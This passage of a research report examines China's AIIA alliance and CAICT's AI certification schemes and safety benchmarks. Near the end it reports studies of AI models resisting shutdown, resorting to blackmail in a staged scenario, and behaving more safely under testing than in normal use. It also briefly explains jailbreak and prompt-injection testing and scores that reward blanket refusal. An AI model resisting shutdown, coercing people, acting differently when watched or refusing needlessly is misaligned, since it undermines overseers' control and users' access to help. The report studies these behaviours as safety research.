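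These totals do not show whether any of the 28 sat on the council. The dataset behind the study records each member's grade and nationality, so it can be used to check this for March 2020. None of the vice-chairs named by Luong and Arnold or New America is foreign, but neither account names them all. A list of members by grade also does not show whether any foreign members sit on the safety governance committee.

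The 2020 list is also too old to show who belongs today. The alliance has more than doubled in size since then, and some of the 28 may have left. Caijing's list of core units for the new entertainment committee has no company from outside China, although it includes Emperor Entertainment, a Hong Kong group.

Foreign companies can have a prominent role in a state-sponsored Chinese alliance, as another alliance, in Shanghai, shows. *上海仪电发起成立上海人工智能发展联盟* (2019), from Shanghai's state-assets commission, lists 22 founders of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Development Alliance, including the Swiss engineering company ABB and the Shanghai branch of Microsoft Research Asia. INESA, a state-owned company that is also a vice-chair of AIIA, led the alliance's founding under the guidance of the city's economic commission. The Shanghai alliance is local and separate from AIIA, so joining one does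 not make a company a member of the other.

Similar names can also cause confusion. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) reports the launch of an "International Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) Global-Link" at a forum for BRICS countries. It may be an offshoot of CAICT's alliance, because MIIT wants more cooperation with BRICS, but the shared abbreviation is weak evidence of a connection. A foreign company invited by Global-Link should ask who runs its secretariat.

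Membership may also cause a foreign company political problems at home. In 2018 AIIA worked with China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned defence group and AIIA vice-chair, on a competition for algorithms that drew on "military-civil integration". A foreign company can join a working group on smart speakers without taking part in such work, but its own government may not make that distinction. The company should check the alliance's other activities, and the other members of its working group, against its export-control obligations before sharing any technology.

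### Does it speak for companies or for the ministry?

AIIA describes itself as "driven by the market and dominated by companies", and its membership list supports the claim that companies dominate. In 2019 an MIIT official described the government and the alliance as matchmakers between AI companies and investors. The start-up iDeepWise won AIIA's medical AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund.

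But the prize also shows how the alliance serves industrial policy, because AIIA helped the state choose which company got the money. AIIA has also argued that authoritative third parties such as itself, rather than private companies, should lead the standardisation of AI chips. Some of its members make chips and might have preferred to set the standards themselves.

At the February 2026 plenary, Gan Xiaobin, a deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department, asked for progress on chips and industrial models, more work with international bodies, and stronger industry self-regulation. The tasks Yu set for the alliance included closer links between chip and model development, more foreign partnerships, and stronger self-discipline. The overlap is too large to be a coincidence, though many Chinese companies would have chosen the first two goals without prompting.

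Within a single committee, companies can learn about rules from CAICT while they are still in draft, and CAICT can learn how companies use the technology. At the founding of the entertainment committee, He Bo, who directs CAICT's Internet law centre, explained the government's draft rules on digital humans, which are computer-generated characters that look and act like people. Du Hua, who founded the talent agency Yuehua, spoke at the same meeting about using digital humans to extend the work of real performers.

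AIIA seems better at conveying policy to companies than at conveying their objections to MIIT. Members can probably influence how a test works or what a specification requires, where CAICT needs their technical knowledge. They have less chance of changing MIIT's priorities through an alliance that CAICT largely runs. A public case in which AIIA opposed an MIIT draft and won would be good evidence that the alliance is more independent, but neither Luong and Arnold nor SESEC describes one. Companies may do their serious lobbying in private, and the largest can go to MIIT directly.

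## How a product is tested and certified

"Trustworthy AI" is CAICT's brand for a group of evaluations, each with its own criteria. CAICT also sells AI tests without the brand. A developer might take a language model to one CAICT team, the platform that runs it to another, and an assistant built on it to a third. Each team's certificate covers only what that team tested.

On 19 November 2026, CAICT's AI Institute warned that some firms were using the academy's name to sell quality evaluations of AI datasets. The Paper's *中国信通院人工智能研究所：个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务* (2026) gives the institute's description of the genuine service, which is the clearest public account of the terms. The service follows two published documents, takes 1 to 1.5 months on average and ends with an independent report to the client. CAICT promises no particular result and has authorised nobody else to provide the service.

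### From application to certificate

Many evaluations begin with a public call for a "first batch" of participants. In 2026 CAICT's terminal laboratory, which tests phones and other devices, invited companies to submit AI platforms for marketing and customer service. The notice gives the standard, the areas the laboratory will examine and a QR code for registering by 30 June. The call is for organisations that already have a platform of this kind or a related tool, such as a call-centre system or an automated calling service, so a company with only a prototype would probably have to wait.

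CAICT chooses the standard when it designs an evaluation, so applicants have little say over it. The customer-service test uses T/CCSA 737-2025, a group standard from a joint working group of the communications standards association and the China Advertising Association. The dataset evaluation uses an MIIT industry standard, YD/T 6486-2025, and a specification numbered TC609-5-2025-04. The AI Institute calls the specification a national standard, but its number lacks the GB prefix that national standards carry. A client that needs a test against a formal national standard should ask about the specification's status before paying.

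A company's main choice is which evaluation to take. A seller of customer-service assistants, for example, could have the whole platform tested or only the security of the agent inside it. The better choice depends on what its customers worry about.

CAICT runs some tests in rounds. For the 2026 safety assessments, companies register first, CAICT tests their products in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. A developer that finishes a model in August may have to wait for the next round. The dataset evaluation seems more flexible, since CAICT gives an average duration for it rather than set months.

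It is less clear who decides the result. CAICT's customer-service notice leaves open whether outside experts review the laboratory's findings. Before signing, an applicant should ask who decides, whether it may contest a finding, and whether it may fix a fault and be tested again.

The dataset client receives a numerical assessment of quality, an analysis of the problems and advice on fixing them. Other evaluations give a grade. Xinhua's *翰智GEO获评信通院生成式引擎（GEO）能力完备性测评“卓越级”* (2026) reports that Guangdong Hanzhi, a company that helps businesses appear in chatbots' answers, received the highest of three grades on 10 October 2026. The article is promotional, but it helps explain how the test is structured. Many other announcements report only that a product has passed.

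CAICT often publishes results at industry events. It released its first results for AI agents at a Beijing conference that it hosted with the Internet Society of China on 8 July 2026, according to Qianlong's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026). Releasing the results as a batch lets every company that passed call itself one of the first.

The customer-service notice does not state a fee, grades or a period of validity. Another state tester, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, publishes more about what happens after the award. In June 2026 it issued *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南*, a 12-page guide to obtaining and keeping its first-level qualification for AI security services. A CAICT client should try to get similar terms into its contract, including an expiry date and a list of product changes that would require a new test.

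### The evaluations on offer

The programme added language models in 2023, two years after the first facial recognition tests. On 12 June that year, a model from the security company Qihoo 360 became the first Chinese language model to pass CAICT's evaluation of basic capabilities, according to TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China* (2023). CAICT's working group on large models had vice-chairs from iFlytek, Huawei and Baidu, which all make such models. Their engineers know what a model can reasonably do, but they also have an interest in which abilities the test rewards.

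Since then, other bodies have published standards for such tests. The Internet Society of China's *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2025), a group standard in force since April 2025, sets technical requirements for large models and methods for evaluating them. The national standard GB/T 45288.2, published in February 2025, also covers evaluation methods and includes a section on test datasets. A company's claim that its product "passed a large-model evaluation" therefore means little unless the company says which document the tester used.

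CAICT also tests the software and machines that models run on. In August 2026 MIIT approved a series of industry standards for large-model platforms, with CAICT as lead drafter. They cover data processing, training, inference (running a trained model to produce answers), and scheduling and maintaining computing resources. Yicai's *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026) reports that four of the standards would take effect on 1 November and describes the series as a basis for evaluating and choosing platforms.

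Tianyi Cloud's *引领人工智能时代* (2025) announces that one of the company's all-in-one AI machines passed three CAICT tests. One test covered lightweight machines, another covered the functions and performance of machines that both train and run models, and the third covered complete computing solutions. Since one product can earn three certificates, the number of certificates is a poor guide to how many products CAICT has tested.

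Some evaluations cover services. In June 2026 Huawei Cloud passed one for "token service quality", according to ITBear's *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估”* (2026). Tokens are the small units of text by which cloud companies measure and sell model use. The test presumably matters most to businesses that buy model access in bulk. Another certificate covers the use of large models on car-service platforms. In CAICT's *CTTL issue the first certificate of LLM capability evaluation*, the laboratory that issued it invites more car-service companies to help research the standards.

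Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, are the newest large group. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026) describes 2025 as a year when AI moved from having abilities to being useful, with agents as an important form. On 21 April 2026 CAICT opened an evaluation of "skills", the packaged tools, data and services that an agent can call on. It has 15 indicators and more than 70 sub-items covering reliable execution, controllable use and compliance. GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch* (2026) adds that reliable execution includes whether a skill works and whether its results can be reproduced. The *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national engineering centre for industrial control security, lists the problems behind the test, including high costs, unclear boundaries and security flaws.

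CAICT can move quickly. On 12 March 2026, according to a headline in National Business Daily, it was looking for companies to help draft standards for "Claw" agents, assistants that work across a user's applications. On 8 July it announced which products had passed its first security evaluation of such agents for businesses. The evaluation may not use those draft standards, but four months is very little time for companies outside the drafting group to learn the criteria and change a product.

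The 2026 safety assessments span these groups and have five categories: the AI system itself, platforms, applications, the use of AI for security work, and infrastructure. Ding mentions tests of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models. The infrastructure category includes an "AI coding autonomy rate", which seems to measure productivity or self-reliance more than safety.

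AI devices are certified under a graded scheme. The first L3 certificates went to 66 products from 17 companies in July 2026, according to Caixin's *首批人工智能终端L3级认证结果公布 17家企业共66款产品获证* (2026). The products were phones and other mobile devices, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits and speakers. These figures cover the whole scheme, so a buyer would need to check which body issued a particular certificate.

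A company can also have its management of AI risk certified by a body other than CAICT. In June 2026 the China Quality Certification Centre certified Wukong, an agent platform from Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk, under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. 网易智能's *钉钉悟空通过首个AI管理体系国际认证* (2026) lists human oversight, training-data quality, fairness and transparency among the areas assessed. Customers outside China are more likely to recognise this certificate than one from CAICT. But unlike a product test, which can show whether the product works, it mainly shows that a company has procedures.

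### A worked example

This table gives an example of a retailer submitting a customer-service platform to CAICT's test under T/CCSA 737-2025. The six areas come from CAICT's notice, but the retailer, checks and scores are invented.

| Area | A check the laboratory could run | Invented score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and service processes | Follow a complaint from the first message to a closed case | 95 |
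| Intelligent functions | Ask questions whose answers are in the retailer's knowledge base | 92 |
| Recommendations and marketing | See whether the system promotes goods that a customer has declined | 90 |
| Contact-centre functions | Ask for a human and time the transfer | 94 |
| Interfaces | Disconnect the order database and watch how the platform copes | 91 |
| Data security | Log in as one customer and request another customer's orders | 55 |

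The average is 86.2. If passing required an average of 80, this platform would pass, even though it shows customers each other's orders. It would fail if every area needed at least 60. It would also fail if data security counted for 40 percent of the total and each of the other areas for 12 percent, because the weighted average would be 77.4.

CAICT's notice lists the test areas but has no scoring rule, so an applicant should look for one in the full standard or ask the laboratory. The applicant should also ask whether one serious fault is enough to fail a product. The national standard behind CAC's filing is easier to check because its pass levels are public.

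A test of the language model alone would probably miss the retailer's main fault, which is that the surrounding software gave the model the other customer's records. The model might still understand the request perfectly and write a clear answer. A buyer who wants to know whether a whole service is safe therefore needs a test of that service, rather than a certificate for the model inside it.

A grade, like an average, can hide a weak result in one area. Hanzhi's evaluation covered six areas, from building a knowledge base and managing distribution channels to security controls. Its top grade could mean strong results in all six, or excellent results in five and a mediocre one in security. A reader would need the scores for each area, and any minimum required, to tell which.

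### What the tester needs to see

The customer-service notice does not list a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), training data or source code among the things an applicant must hand over. But it does not set out the terms of access at all, so CAICT may still require them. The requirements probably vary by evaluation, so it is useful for foreign developers to ask what each one needs technically.

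Testers need only an interface to send a model questions and score its answers, so the developer can keep the model on its own servers. The developer must guarantee that the model stays the same during the test, since it could otherwise swap in one that answers more cautiously. A fixed version number and a log of changes would remove most of this risk without disclosing the weights.

Datasets are different because the data are the product, so CAICT can hardly measure their quality and analyse their faults without seeing at least a sample. The evaluation covers general datasets, general datasets for an industry and specialist datasets. Even a sample of specialist data may be commercially valuable or contain personal information. A client could offer to let CAICT examine the data on the client's premises, though CAICT may not accept this for every test.

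Agents and platforms fall in between. A security tester can learn a lot from a test account but may also need records of what the agent did. Unisound, a Chinese AI company whose agent passed the July 2026 evaluation, says its product keeps a full audit trail and runs tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. A tester checking such claims would want to read the logs and try to get out of the sandbox. Source code would help the tester find hidden faults, but the tester can do much of the work without it.

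A test can also extend to a company's past work. On 14 October 2026 the terminal laboratory opened an evaluation of generative engine optimisation (GEO) firms like Hanzhi. According to Yicai's *中国信通院启动首批 “生成式引擎优化（GEO）服务能力”评估* (2026), the laboratory will use companies' actual business to assess how they manage high-risk cases. That could expose customer names, contracts and unpublished campaigns, so an applicant may need its customers' consent before showing these records.

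A company should confirm that it is dealing with CAICT before sharing anything. The firms in the November fraud warning claimed their fake evaluations would help companies get approval to send data abroad or record data as an asset in their accounts. Foreign companies are an obvious target for the offer of help with sending data abroad. A consultant may still help an applicant prepare, but one who offers to run the dataset evaluation on CAICT's behalf, or guarantees a good result, contradicts the AI Institute's statement.

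### What a certificate is worth

A CAICT certificate has little legal effect and does not replace the filing with CAC. The AI Institute says it does not obtain official qualifications for dataset clients.

A certificate could help indirectly with the filing if the test covers the same topics as CAC's. A company might reuse its test questions, or find out early that its model gives unacceptable answers. But many CAICT evaluations barely relate to the content risks in the filing standard. Good results for token service or call-centre software do not show how a model answers a political question. A company mainly concerned with the filing should spend its money on the filing test first.

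CAC can also use testers with closer ties to it. In May 2026 the national computer emergency team announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative* (2026). MIIT could also turn to another of its institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which has recruited companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. The institute argues that current frameworks do not meet the needs of safety governance. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reports that the institute wants a standard testing platform to support industrial compliance. If regulators adopted either programme, CAICT's safety certificates could lose some of their value.

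Certificates probably matter more in procurement. CAICT recommends its customer-service criteria for choosing products and for project acceptance, when a buyer checks that a supplier has delivered what it promised. Tianyi Cloud also says its three hardware tests help buyers. A purchasing department that cannot test an AI machine itself may find a CAICT result useful, and a manager can point to it if the purchase goes wrong.

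The documents for each public tender determine whether the certificate earns points, so a supplier should read several recent sets from its target customers before paying for a test. If a tender asks for a CAICT certificate by name, the supplier should also ask whether an equivalent result from another laboratory would count. This matters especially for a foreign company that already has test reports from other laboratories.

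Companies use their results most visibly in marketing. In its article, Hanzhi presents its grade as a stronger basis for trust among large corporate customers. It also claims that its technology, delivery and security have passed checks at every stage of its work, which is a broad claim to base on one grade. Tianyi Cloud uses the phrase "authoritative certification" in its headline, while the text below describes three tests that the product passed. The name of the evaluation is more informative than the adjectives used to promote it.

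At the July conference, a Unisound application that checks technical documents passed a "trusted evaluation registration" for internet agents. This scheme is separate from CAC's local registration of AI applications, though a foreign reader could easily confuse the two. A supplier that offers a registration number as proof of legal compliance should say which body issued it.

Different CAICT programmes can also test nearly the same thing. Hanzhi received its GEO grade under a programme called Zhuji four days before the terminal laboratory opened its own GEO evaluation. Both came after state television exposed firms that used GEO to plant false information in AI answers and CAC made such data poisoning a target of its 2026 campaign. The Zhuji test mainly assesses whether a firm can deliver the service and control its risks. The laboratory's test includes whether the information is true, whether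 AI-generated content is labelled, and what firms promise their clients. A buyer worried about false information would probably learn more from the laboratory's test, although both results carry CAICT's name.

### What outsiders can check

CAICT usually announces the broad areas a test covers, and it often names a standard that a buyer can look up. But an outsider who knows that the skills evaluation has 15 indicators would still need the test tasks, the scoring rules and the product's settings to repeat it. CAICT has a good reason to keep some tasks secret, because developers could train their systems to pass them. It could still publish old tasks after each round, along with a few examples of answers that passed and failed.

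In the dataset evaluation, CAICT gives the full report to the organisation that commissioned the work, so a buyer should ask the supplier for a copy. The supplier may have good reason to remove details that would help an attacker, but if it refuses to show even the scores and the list of unresolved faults, the buyer should give the certificate little weight.

Failure rates would help a buyer judge how hard a test is. A buyer cannot tell from a list of winners whether the 66 devices that reached L3 were a small share of those that tried or nearly all of them. Ding found a similar problem in CAICT's safety research. A November 2025 report describes serious risks in Chinese models but leaves most of the results anonymous. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, and it lets CAICT warn the industry about a fault without embarrassing one developer, but a customer cannot tell whether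 it uses the faulty model.

CAICT's dataset evaluation includes suggestions for improvement. If a client follows them and returns for a second test, CAICT will be judging changes it recommended. The result may still be fair, but an important buyer could reasonably ask a different laboratory to repeat part of the test.

The version is the easiest thing to check. Qihoo's 2023 result was for 360GPT-S2-V8, and a customer could compare that name with the model on sale. This is harder with cloud services because a developer can change the model without changing the product's name. For an agent, a new skill or wider permissions may matter as much as a new model. A buyer should ask for the version and settings that CAICT tested, the test date and a list of later changes, then rerun a few of the most important checks on the product it will receive.

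## What the safety benchmarks measure and what they found

The AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT built with AIIA's safety governance committee, compares several models on the same questions, whereas a CAICT certificate covers one product. CAICT published the first results on 10 April 2024. Later rounds tested how well models resist attacks, how often they make things up, and how safely they handle code.

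### The question bank

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, gives the fullest English account of the benchmark's design. At that time, the question bank held 400,000 questions in Chinese, across text, images and video. By January 2026 it had more than a million test items and covered over 30 types of risk, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how the industry governs AI safety. More than 30 organisations helped to start the benchmark.

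In August 2024 the questions fell into three groups, which CAICT still uses:

- social ethics, which covers bias, insults and hatred, mental and physical health, "public order and morality", and a category called "AI consciousness"
- data security, which covers personal privacy and corporate secrets
- "bottom lines and red lines", which covers politically sensitive and illegal content

That month CAICT also added attacks to its tests. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its safety rules. CAICT now uses more than 20 such methods. They matter because a model that refuses a direct request for something harmful may comply when the same request is placed inside a story or a document.

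CAICT made the samples for its code test from fragments of real open-source projects, but neither its 2026 report nor *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives the origin of the main question bank or states whether people or another model mark the answers. The marker has a lot of discretion, because two careful people could disagree about whether an answer on religion or public morality is appropriate.

### How the score works

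CAICT gave each model two scores in the first round. The responsibility score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score counts those answers and also counts refusals:

responsibility score = good answers ÷ all questions

safety score = (good answers + refusals) ÷ all questions

The first round had 7,343 questions. The models and answer counts in this example are invented:

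| Invented model | Good answers | Refusals | Bad answers | Responsibility score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,500 | 1,100 | 743 | 74.9% | 89.9% |
| B | 6,200 | 300 | 843 | 84.4% | 88.5% |
| C | 0 | 7,343 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Model A is slightly safer than model B, but it refuses nearly four times as many questions. Model C gets a perfect safety score but is useless. A buyer therefore needs both numbers, and the difference between them is the refusal rate. CAC's filing test guards against the same problem by including a bank of questions that a model should answer.

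A refusal is sometimes the best response, such as when a user asks how to make a poison. Under the definitions, it would still not count towards the responsibility score unless the marker treats a refusal with a good explanation as an answer. A very cautious model and a sensible one could therefore lose the same points.

As in the product tests, an overall score can hide a weak area. If the first round's 12 categories were of equal size, a model that answered half the questions on dangerous chemicals badly and all the others perfectly would have a safety score of 95.8 percent.

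### The published rounds

CAICT aimed to publish results every quarter. It released the second-quarter results for 2024 on 30 July and was recruiting models for the third quarter by 16 August, but the scores from those two rounds are hard to find. More is known about these rounds:

| Round | Models | What CAICT tested | Are scores tied to named models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024, published 10 April | Eight language models, one of them foreign | Twelve categories of harmful or sensitive output | No |
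| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Nine multimodal and seven language models | Resistance to attacks | No |
| First quarter of 2025, published 8 May | Number and names not reported | Hallucination | No |
| July 2025 | Fifteen models from three Chinese developers | Safety of code models | Mostly not |

The eight models in the first round were Qwen1.5, 360gpt-pro, ChatGLM3, Baichuan, SenseChat, AquilaChat2, InternLM and Meta's Llama 2. CAICT published this list but left the models' names off the scores. Even with names, the scores would have been a poor comparison of Chinese and American AI, because CAICT tested a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, while the largest Chinese model had 72 billion parameters.

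Three of the twelve categories dealt with bias, by ethnicity, religion or gender. Another three covered material that a model should protect, namely personal data, corporate secrets and intellectual property. The other six were violence, pornography, dangerous chemicals, psychological pressure, "anti-human" tendencies, and public order and morality. None of the twelve was explicitly about politics, although the public-order questions may have touched on it.

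The fourth-quarter 2024 round included DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a model that takes images and text. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding's 2025 check of three Chinese safety benchmarks, found that CAICT's was by far the most regularly updated. The SuperCLUE group had last added models to its safety benchmark in January 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Flames benchmark had not changed since December 2023.

Ding also thought that CAICT's tests were becoming narrower, because the May 2025 update covered only hallucination. He corrected this after finding the code tests. Outsiders can easily miss part of the programme, as Ding did, because CAICT spreads its results over announcements, slides and long reports.

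### Hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent answer that does not fit the facts or the user's request. In Ma's *人工智能幻觉，怎么破？*, a Global Times report on an expert forum, Shi Lin of CAICT divides hallucinations into three kinds. A model may invent an event or a source, contradict what it wrote earlier in a long conversation, or produce a picture that does not match the text prompt.

CAICT reports rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal ones. All fifteen models in the results that Ding describes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* exceeded 10 percent, and their rates differed widely. These rates depend heavily on the questions. A test made of obscure facts and false premises will produce far more errors than ordinary use, so a rate of 10 percent does not mean that a typical customer gets a wrong answer one time in ten.

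CAICT recommends that developers testing their own models compare answers with trusted sources and with a database of standard questions and answers. It also suggests checking whether the model understood the request and stayed consistent with the conversation. A company that did this with its own documents could get a more useful figure than an industry average.

The University of Hong Kong's business school disclosed more about the results of another Chinese-language test. In September 2025 it published a ranking of 37 Chinese and American models by how well they avoid hallucination. Two modes of OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and second, followed by Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus models. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro ranked highest among the Chinese models but was well behind the leaders. These models are now old, but a buyer could at least look up a product by name, while CAICT's results are better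 suited to showing that the whole industry has a problem.

### Code, attacks and hidden reasoning

The code test is more specialised. CAICT made risky samples from fragments of real projects, then used attack methods to turn the samples into malicious instructions. The resulting set has more than 15,000 items covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of task and 13 attack methods.

In July 2025 CAICT graded fifteen models by risk. It rated one "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high. Two of the models came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. CAICT anonymised most of the results, but at least five of the Qwen models must have been rated medium or high, because eleven models received those grades and only six came from DeepSeek and Zhipu.

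The grades are more alarming than the average certificate announcement, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing poor results about an industry it also promotes. But a high-risk grade is hard to act on without knowing what kind of code the model produced. Writing insecure code for an honest programmer is a different danger from helping a criminal write malware, and the two need different fixes.

CAICT's November 2025 safety research report, as summarised by ChinAI, found that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 showed a "200% surge" in its rate of harmful output when testers tried to lead it astray. Taken literally, this means the rate tripled. It could have risen from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

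CAICT also worked with Ant Group, a financial technology company, to test DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Sensitive categories came up in 6 percent of its reasoning processes, which CAICT called a new kind of content risk. Some services show the reasoning to users, so a filter that checks only the final answer would miss this material. CAICT and Ant were looking for content that should not appear, while safety researchers elsewhere often read models' reasoning for signs of cheating or deception.

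The same report includes a fault that researchers at Peking University found in R1. Random characters, or an ordinary question about the distance between two paths in a tree (a structure in mathematics and computing), could make the model reason without stopping. This would not harm a reader, but an attacker could use it to waste a company's computing power. Testing a model against a list of forbidden topics would never reveal this kind of risk.

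There is less published evidence on agents. CAICT's 2026 assessments include automated safety tests involving agents, but CAICT classes them under the use of AI for security work, so they may measure how well an agent finds faults in other systems more than whether the agent itself is safe. The July 2026 security evaluation of business agents examined the products more directly, but the published result was a list of those that passed.

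### Safety inside Fangsheng

The safety benchmark is one part of Fangsheng, CAICT's general system for testing large models, which also covers what a model can do and whether a product is mature enough to use. CAICT launched the first version in 2022 and the second in 2023. It developed the third, the first to be called Fangsheng, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Tianjin University and a state laboratory for cognitive intelligence.

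By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Several experts consulted for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* said companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps sell a product. This may explain why CAICT treats capability and safety results so differently.

On 9 April 2025, at AIIA's plenary in Nanjing, Wei Kai presented Fangsheng's results for the first quarter. According to Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal*, which uses "FactTesting" as Fangsheng's English name, Baidu's Wenxin 4.5 led in basic abilities and its Wenxin X1 led in reasoning. By then Fangsheng had completed six rounds and tested more than 200 models. Baidu obviously had a reason to publicise this ranking, which it could do only because the results named the leaders. A month later,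 CAICT published its hallucination results without attributing the scores to companies.

Anonymity may help CAICT recruit companies, but it gives developers little commercial reason to improve their safety scores, whereas they can advertise better capability scores. CAICT could reduce this imbalance by naming only the safest few models.

Fangsheng has a regulatory purpose as well as a commercial one. In its 2024 report on the system, CAICT called the hidden risks of AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI might take over from humans. However, the additions planned for 2025 were mostly about capability. They covered multimodal understanding, image and video generation, and early tests of agents.

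### Chinese content rules and shared harms

Many of the benchmark's categories also appear in foreign safety tests, including hateful language, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, leaks of personal data and help with violent crime. The Chinese questions may use different examples, since insults and stereotypes vary between societies, but a foreign evaluator would recognise the harms.

Questions on politically sensitive content instead test whether a model keeps to limits set by the Chinese state, and a model can fail them by giving an accurate answer. An academic dataset, *ChineseSafe* (2024), shows how much Chinese safety testing follows such rules. It was built to align with China's regulations on moderating internet content and has 205,034 examples in four classes and ten subclasses.

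Some categories mix content that most countries would consider harmful with content that many would not. "Public order and morality" could include a call to riot or a peaceful protest, and illegal content includes both fraud and some political speech because Chinese law prohibits both. A foreign company cannot separate the two kinds of content using an overall score, so it should ask CAICT for results by category and for sample questions before treating a low score as a safety problem. If it plans to sell in China, it will still need to fix both kinds of failure.

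### How much of this is about frontier risk?

The benchmark has touched on frontier risk from the beginning, but only slightly. The first round had questions about dangerous chemicals and "anti-human" tendencies. The "AI consciousness" category also includes an item that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same, and CAICT's graphic had other typing errors, so the item may have been meant to test for appeals for power, which is how Ding translates it.

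The two readings suggest different tests. A model that asks for rights might mislead users about whether it has feelings, while one that seeks power would be a more direct danger. On either reading, a questionnaire can record only what a model writes. A model could deny wanting power and still take more access than it needs when working as an agent, and another could write a speech about ruling the world because the user asked for a story.

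Tests of dangerous capability instead measure whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, guide someone through a step in making a weapon, or carry out a long task without supervision. Checking whether the model refuses is not enough, because somebody may later remove its safeguards, particularly if its weights are downloadable. The evaluator also has to find out what the model could do without them.

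CAICT's 2026 report makes much the same distinction. It lists CAICT's own benchmark under content safety testing and the work of METR, an American organisation that tests for dangerous capabilities, under a separate heading. Its discussion of loss of control draws on experiments by other researchers. Palisade Research, for example, found that OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. Another study in the report found that reasoning models with up to 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's R1, behaved more safely during tests than in normal use.

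The report also recommends ways to catch such behaviour, including disguising a test as a routine task and monitoring the model's reasoning as well as its output. Most of the examples come from American and British researchers. CAICT's staff clearly follow this work closely, so lack of knowledge is probably not why the published rounds omit such tests. These tests cost more than a question bank, need specialists in fields such as biology, and do not help a company with its filing.

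Earlier, in October 2023, AIIA announced a programme with similar aims called "Deep Alignment", which was to produce a guide and tools for checking whether general-purpose AI follows human values. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found no results from it a year later.

Version 2.0 of the benchmark may change this. It has five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and "frontier". The text of CAICT's report doesn't explain which tests belong to the frontier dimension. They could measure whether a model can help with weapons and evade human control, or they could just cover new products such as agents. Results for named capabilities, with a description of the tasks, would show which. For now, a good score is useful evidence about a model's answers but weak evidence about its most dangerous abilities.

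### Comparison with AILuminate

The closest foreign counterpart is AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared tests for AI. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first full version and its open development process. Version 1.1 covers 12 hazard categories and tests single exchanges of one prompt and one response, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* The hazards include violent crime, sexual content, self-harm, unqualified specialist advice, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

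MLCommons also has a trial version in Simplified Chinese, which makes the comparison easier. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the imagined user as someone with little or moderate knowledge who wants to hurt others or themselves. MLCommons tests whole systems as a customer would use them, including any filters around the model. CAICT's first round listed models by name and size, so a good result from CAICT and a good result from MLCommons could mean different things, even for the same developer.

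AILuminate grades systems from Poor to Excellent, mainly by comparing them with a reference that MLCommons makes by combining two of the safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A "Good" system is about as safe as that reference. In one report from the Chinese trial, the Good band for violent crime covers systems whose responses break the standard about 23 to 68 percent of the time, so a system could fail on half of these prompts and still be graded Good. CAICT's percentages are easier to understand in this respect, but MLCommons explains more clearly how it turns results into grades.

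Foreign evaluators have also withheld model names. MLCommons does so in its Chinese trial because the test is still under development. The British institute began the same way, identifying five models by colour in its first results, published in May 2024, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). But it tested the models' safeguards and their cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, so its results had little in common with those from CAICT's first round a month earlier.

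Other foreign tests do name Chinese models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from a Stanford safety benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Average | Content safety | System and operational risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
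| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

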